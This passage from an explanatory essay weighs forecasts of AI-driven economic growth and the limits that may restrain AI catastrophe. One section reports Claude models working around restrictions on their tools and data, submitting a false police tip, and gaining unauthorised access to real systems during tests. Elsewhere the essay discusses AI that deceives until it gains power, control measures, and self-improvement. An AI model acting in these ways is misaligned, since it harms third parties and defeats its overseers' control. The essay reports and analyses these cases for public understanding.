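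These odds are a poor measure of what either side believes. The bet favours Moll if he puts the probability anywhere below 20 per cent, and he considers growth above 10 per cent "extremely unlikely". MacAskill's side would be paid in a world so rich that the money might mean little to them, so they need a probability above 20 per cent for the bet to be attractive for its own sake. The threshold is also so high that Moll would win even with growth of 12 per cent a year from 2028 to 2033, which would nearly double the average American's income.

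### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company with an interest in the subject. They work out what three sets of assumptions would imply by the start of 2030, but they don't predict growth or give probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
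| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the growth that Anthropic's chief executive has talked about. In that scenario, office and professional workers would earn 11.5 per cent less than they would without AI, and nearly one in five would be unemployed. Builders, carers and others whose work AI could not do would earn about a third more, because their work would have become the bottleneck. Total wages would hardly change, so almost all of the gain would go to the owners of capital.

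The scenarios' assumptions are easier to check than their results. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work done with AI, which was about 1.4 per cent in mid-2026. By 2030 that share would have to be about three times as large for the modest scenario, nearly nine times for the substantial one and 21 times for the extreme one. The three paths stay close together until the end of 2027, so today's weak productivity figures can't rule any of them out.

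The model leaves out robots, financial crises, disasters and the drag on the economy when unemployed people spend less. Ignoring that drag raises its growth estimates, probably most in the extreme scenario, where the people losing their jobs are among those who spend the most. Leaving out robots lowers the estimates.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions that the Forecasting Research Institute collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 specialists at AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In every group, the median forecast for American growth in the years to 2030 was about 2.5 per cent, which is slightly above official forecasts and far below explosive growth.

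They also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance. Even if it happened, their median forecast was growth of 3.3 per cent in the years to 2030 and 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s. The AI specialists' forecast for the late 2040s was 5.3 per cent.

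This answer is surprisingly low. A machine that can do most of what people do, and design its successors, should remove many of the bottlenecks that economists usually cite. The scenario described only what AI could do, so respondents may have expected laws and habits to delay its use. But delay would explain a low forecast for 2030 better than one for the 2040s. Some respondents may have been reluctant to forecast anything outside living memory. Only a small fraction of the invited experts took part, though weighting the economists' answers to represent those invited made little difference.

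Karger and colleagues calculated that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. If so, better benchmark scores alone won't narrow the disagreement much.

### Checking the work and wanting the output

Carl Benedikt Frey, who helped write the 47 per cent forecast, now thinks that the main bottleneck will be checking AI's work. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that computers made it faster to find and calculate things, and that people could trust a spreadsheet's arithmetic. AI writes the report itself and may invent a source, so whoever is responsible for the report must check it, which takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

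Frey calls this the verification tax. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to write a motion and one hour to check it. If AI writes the motion in a minute but checking it takes three hours, because the lawyer has to look up every case, the job takes about three hours instead of five. In 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell skipped that step and filed an emergency motion with made-up citations, which its opponents found.

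An AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 per cent in a study of customer support, where answers are easy to judge. But in a trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19 per cent longer with AI, partly because they had to review and correct its code. The trial used tools from early 2025, when AI could complete only much shorter tasks than it can now, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers today.

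The burden of checking AI's work will probably vary by task. It should be tiny where a computer can do the checking, and a firm whose AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff could check only a sample of the work, as factories do. Frey's argument is stronger where mistakes are rare but ruinous, or where nobody can tell for years whether the work was good. He also warns that firms that stop hiring junior lawyers and analysts will eventually have nobody who can check the work.

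Most studies of AI and growth consider how much more the economy could produce, but Coyle argues that output has economic value only if people want it. In her view, once a problem is solved, it stops driving growth, which then comes from meeting needs that people still have. Printing changed Europe but makes up 0.5 per cent of British GDP today, although a monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have expected it to become the main source of growth. Coyle expects value to shift to trust, relationships and things made by hand.

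This is a good argument against expecting AI companies to become most of the economy, but a weaker one against fast growth, because people who save money on cheaper legal advice can spend it on something else. Growth would slow if they spent most of it on things that only other people can provide, such as companionship from a nurse, but not if they wanted bigger houses and robots could build them.

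### Chips, electricity and capital

The jump in memory-chip prices suggests that chips are already a constraint. Carollo and colleagues say that prices of some data-centre goods may rise further for a time as demand grows faster than production capacity. New factories take years to build. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. A similar plant begun today would therefore add little supply before 2030, although manufacturers can expand existing plants sooner, and better software gets more work out of each chip.

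Electricity could become the tighter limit by about 2028. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. A company can build a data centre in a year or two, but power plants completed in 2023 had typically waited about five years between requesting a grid connection and starting operation. Some places are already short of power. Companies can avoid the queue by installing their own gas turbines, but these are expensive and also have waiting lists.

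Money for AI would become scarce if spending kept growing quickly, though it isn't scarce yet. If data-centre spending doubled every year from its present 2.5 per cent of American GDP, it would reach 20 per cent in 2029, more than all other private investment. Furman finds that this other investment has fallen from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Over the past year, spending on new factories fell by 22 per cent, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13 per cent each. AI may be drawing money and builders away from them, though offices have had other problems since the pandemic.

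In the extreme scenario studied by Korinek and colleagues, a shortage of capital could halve AI's boost to GDP, and workers would lose the most. GDP in 2030 is 43 per cent higher than without AI if investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return, but only 21 per cent higher if capital is hard to raise. The average wage rises by 30 per cent in the first case and falls by 9 per cent in the second.

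### What interest rates imply

Interest rates may reflect what investors expect from AI, and investors have more at stake than survey respondents. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that long-term interest rates, after inflation, would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or to have died by then. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

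A common version of the theory is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + 2 × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

The factor of 2 reflects how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and economists disagree about the exact number. If investors became certain that growth would rise from 2 to 10 per cent, real rates should rise by about 16 percentage points. A one-in-ten chance of that faster growth would have a much smaller effect. Long-term American real rates were around 2 per cent in 2025, which suggests that few investors were counting on explosive growth.

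Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how rates on American government bonds changed around 30 releases of leading AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Investors therefore seem to take AI seriously, but faster growth should raise rates rather than lower them.

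The simplest theory implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 points. The growth interpretation is hard to believe because, over 30 releases, the loss would add up to about 1.5 points, most of the growth that Americans normally expect.

Yields may fall even if investors are becoming more optimistic. The gains from AI may go to wealthy shareholders, who save much of their income and put some of those savings into bonds. People who own few shares may expect AI to make them poorer, and save more as a precaution. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which Howard Kung and James Paron helped write, also argues that falling yields need not mean lower growth expectations. According to Andrews and Farboodi, its explanation is that good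 news about AI improves the government's future finances, so investors see government bonds as safer and accept a lower return.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models, which only their owners can run, but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

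Share prices are easier to interpret, but they reflect expected company profits, not expected growth in the whole economy. Furman notes that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Investors evidently expect these firms to make a great deal of money, but the firms could do that by taking it from other firms, even if the economy kept growing at its usual 2 per cent.

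## Do the same limits make catastrophe unlikely?

Mistakes, regulators and a shortage of chips may delay disasters from AI as well as benefits, but some of these limits restrain harm much less. People who doubt that AI will bring explosive growth often doubt, for the same reasons, that it will cause a catastrophe, but those reasons only partly support the second conclusion.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent, so it would not count. A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would not count either, although most people would call it a disaster.

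### Intelligence and power

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that ordinary limits will prevent a catastrophe. They argue that the important question is how much power AI has, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, rather than how intelligent it becomes. People today are biologically much the same as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare AI with people who use it, and expect AI to far outperform them only in a few areas, such as chess, where speed matters most.

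Intelligence and power are different things. *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) points out that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came from a party, an army and a police force that obeyed him, and a machine that is brilliant at mathematics has none of these. But his colleagues gave him some of that power when they made him general secretary in 1922. The post seemed mainly administrative, and he used it to put his supporters into jobs across the party. People could also give AI systems power in small, convenient steps without deciding to put them in charge.

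Narayanan and Kapoor propose controlling those steps. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they don't think its power has to grow with them. Engineers can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and have it stop automatically when it crosses a set limit. Auditors can test it before release, and operators can monitor it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose to a less careful competitor. They expect companies to adopt the other controls largely out of self-interest, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth paying for.

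In a famous thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI that behaved well only until it had enough power would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it.

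Defences outside the AI would remain even if these controls failed. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. This is the most persuasive part of the case because it doesn't depend on any AI behaving well. In slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan wrote of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor leave out military AI, though they agree it is a concern.

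### Why harm can need less cooperation

A new drug reaches patients only if its developer, a regulator, a hospital and a doctor all agree to it, and any of them can stop it. When a single group can cause a harm by itself, everyone who is able to cause it has to refrain. Suppose 1,000 groups could each release a destructive computer worm, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

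1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A single accident can also spread widely. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights.

Layers of defence shift the odds back towards the defender, because an attack has to get through all of them. If four independent defences each stop 90 per cent of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 succeeds. But if AI makes attacks cheap enough for criminals to launch 10,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 63 per cent. The defences may also share a weakness. Four security programs that rely on the same faulty software may offer little more protection than one.

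AI can also help defenders. Google has added language models to tools that test open-source software by feeding it unexpected inputs, so that programmers can fix flaws before attackers find them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that making models useless for finding flaws would mostly hurt defenders, because determined attackers can train their own.

However, some harms are hard for a small group to cause. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. But its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 caused no known infections, and its nerve-gas attack on the city's underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people when it might have killed thousands.

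### Which limits restrain harm?

Unreliable AI is more useful to a criminal than to a hospital. A criminal whose program breaks into 2 per cent of the computers it attacks can attack 500, expect to get into ten, and lose little from the 490 failures. No hospital could use a diagnostic tool with that record. But an AI trying to seize lasting power would have to complete a long series of steps while people tried to stop it, and one mistake could expose the plan. Unreliability therefore protects better against a takeover than against crime, and it makes accidents more likely.

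The need for human knowledge does little to limit harms that require nothing new. Most software already contains flaws that attackers could exploit, and most frauds reuse old ideas. The limit is stronger where a harm depends on practical skill learned in a laboratory, as Aum Shinrikyo discovered. AI might make some of that skill easier to acquire, which is one reason to take biological weapons seriously. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk.

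AI companies have commercial incentives to make safe products, but these don't apply to someone who steals a model or downloads an open one. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the incentives with self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo leads. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that the market did not discipline social media companies in the same way, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a harm. Customers and courts also can't punish a company for a catastrophe until it has happened, and racing between firms weakens these incentives further.

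Slow adoption can protect people or endanger them. An AI can't easily crash a power grid if nobody has connected it to one. But criminals can use a new tool the day they get it, while the organisations they attack may take months to update their computers. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released an update that would have stopped it, but many organisations had not installed it.

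Of these limits, the need for physical inputs probably comes closest to restraining harm as much as benefit. An AI that designed a million military robots would still need factories, metal and electricity to build them. The main exceptions are things that copy themselves, such as computer worms and biological viruses, since a small amount can spread without a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore concentrate on screening orders for the materials needed to make biological weapons.

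### How much better has AI become at hacking?

These limits restrain cyberattacks less than any other kind of harm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. An attacker needs to find a flaw in a program and exploit it, for example by working out an input that makes the program run the attacker's commands. Anthropic said Mythos was much better at both.

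Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some of the early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos, which undercuts some sceptics' argument that the two models were equally good.

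The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million worth of free use of Mythos, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on the search. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

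The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on simulated networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on attacks with many steps. Mythos fully took over one network in three out of ten attempts, which no other model had done. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

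Some security professionals thought governments had overreacted. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said the response went beyond what was known about its real-world use, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described how people still direct such models and check their results. Both articles appeared in May, and AI has improved since.

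Mythos is good evidence that a dangerous capability can jump ahead of its trend, but weak evidence about catastrophe, because even a very damaging hack would have to lead to something else, such as a war or a long failure of food and power supplies, to kill a tenth of humanity. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Fixing flaws faster would have been difficult for the hospitals that WannaCry disrupted.

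### What AI agents did on real websites

AI can also take harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact.

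In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone who matched the description, though the site contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Anthropic attributed most of the unintended actions to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

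Anthropic had already disclosed more serious cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

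The AI Security Institute reported another set of incidents in August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). As in the four earlier incidents, the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were switched off, so these results don't show how often a customer's model would do the same.

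These incidents count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect most risks to come from deployment, but here the harm happened during tests. They also expect AI to prove itself in safe settings before people trust it with more, but Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for about nine months when it sent the false tip. But Anthropic reacted much as they would predict. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company changed its training and cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

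None of the incidents shows that Claude was trying to gain power, and working around a restriction to finish a task is very different from planning to take over. But a more capable model with the same habit could do far more damage, and people may not notice in time, since some of these incidents were discovered only after a delay.

### AI that improves AI

Some of these limits could weaken quickly if AI took over AI research, because each better AI would do the next round of research faster. This process, called recursive self-improvement, accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the remaining problems harder.

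Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each round doubles AI's research speed. The table shows how many months each of the first five rounds would take, depending on how much more work each round requires than the one before.

| Work required | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much each round | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 37 |
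| Twice as much each round | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 3 times as much each round | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | 158 |
| 1.5 times as much, but half the work is experiments that don't get faster | 12 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 97 |

If each round requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. Any number of rounds would then fit into four years, unless something else stopped them. If each round requires three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress soon becomes very slow.

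Limited computing power can also slow the loop. Researchers test ideas by training models, and with a fixed number of chips, even a very fast AI researcher has to wait for the results. In the example, this wait is enough to turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one. More chips would shorten the wait, as would better judgement about which experiments to run. Nobody knows which set of assumptions is closest to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to keep growing gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins.

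The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

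Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR thought the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If AI's share is the same across METR's whole range, the factor could be from about 1.2 to 2.4.

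The forecasters had not expected this. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even their most aggressive model gave a less than 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Revising a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but a forecast that moves this far because of one estimate could also move back. Progress in 2025 had been slower than *AI 2027* predicted.

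Lifland and colleagues also extended several simpler trends, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One used AI company employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Such reports can be badly wrong, as in METR's 2025 trial, where programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Sceptics reply that AI hasn't yet automated open-ended research. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI agents ran hundreds of tests but wrote two papers that reviewers rejected. A 1.7-fold acceleration is compatible with this, because AI could produce it by doing 41 per cent of the work instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed. Research then couldn't go any faster until AI took over more of the work. However, the sceptics' objection is more convincing about 2026 than about 2027, because METR has found that models are improving at some of the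 research tasks that are hardest to score.

Even very fast self-improvement would not by itself be a catastrophe, because the harm would depend on what the AI did and what it could control. But it would probably make AI more reliable and less dependent on human knowledge, and leave people less time to test each system and strengthen their defences. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher behave as intended, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

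### How much risk do forecasters see?

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 per cent. For an AI catastrophe, as the organisers defined it, the medians were about 2 and 12 per cent. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

The Forecasting Research Institute later chose people who were especially worried or especially sceptical about the risks of AI, and had them discuss the subject for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. Their estimates were much closer when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, so part of their disagreement was about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

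Nobody can yet tell which group is right, even from the tournament's short-term results. Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no real basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past cases nor a precise model.

A small probability can still justify precautions when the possible loss is enormous. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, multiplied by a population of about 8 billion, gives around 30 million expected deaths. Aviation regulators already guard against much smaller probabilities, generally requiring that any failure likely to destroy an airliner happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

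Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against people's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More observations brought the estimate down to almost nothing. But the astronomers were right to keep watching while the estimate was 2 per cent. And unlike an asteroid, the most dangerous kind of AI may be impossible to observe until someone has built it.

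Deciding which precautions would help is harder. Suppose that a law allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. In expectation, that would save about 800,000 lives. But if the law also concentrated power or left defenders without good tools, it could increase other risks by just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such restrictions would make catastrophes more likely.

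Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would help whether or not superintelligence is possible, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, building early-warning systems and fixing software faster. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent should want these too, but would probably consider them far too little. Agreement is harder to reach on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think that making powerful AI widely available would help society withstand misuse, but they accept that it could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control.
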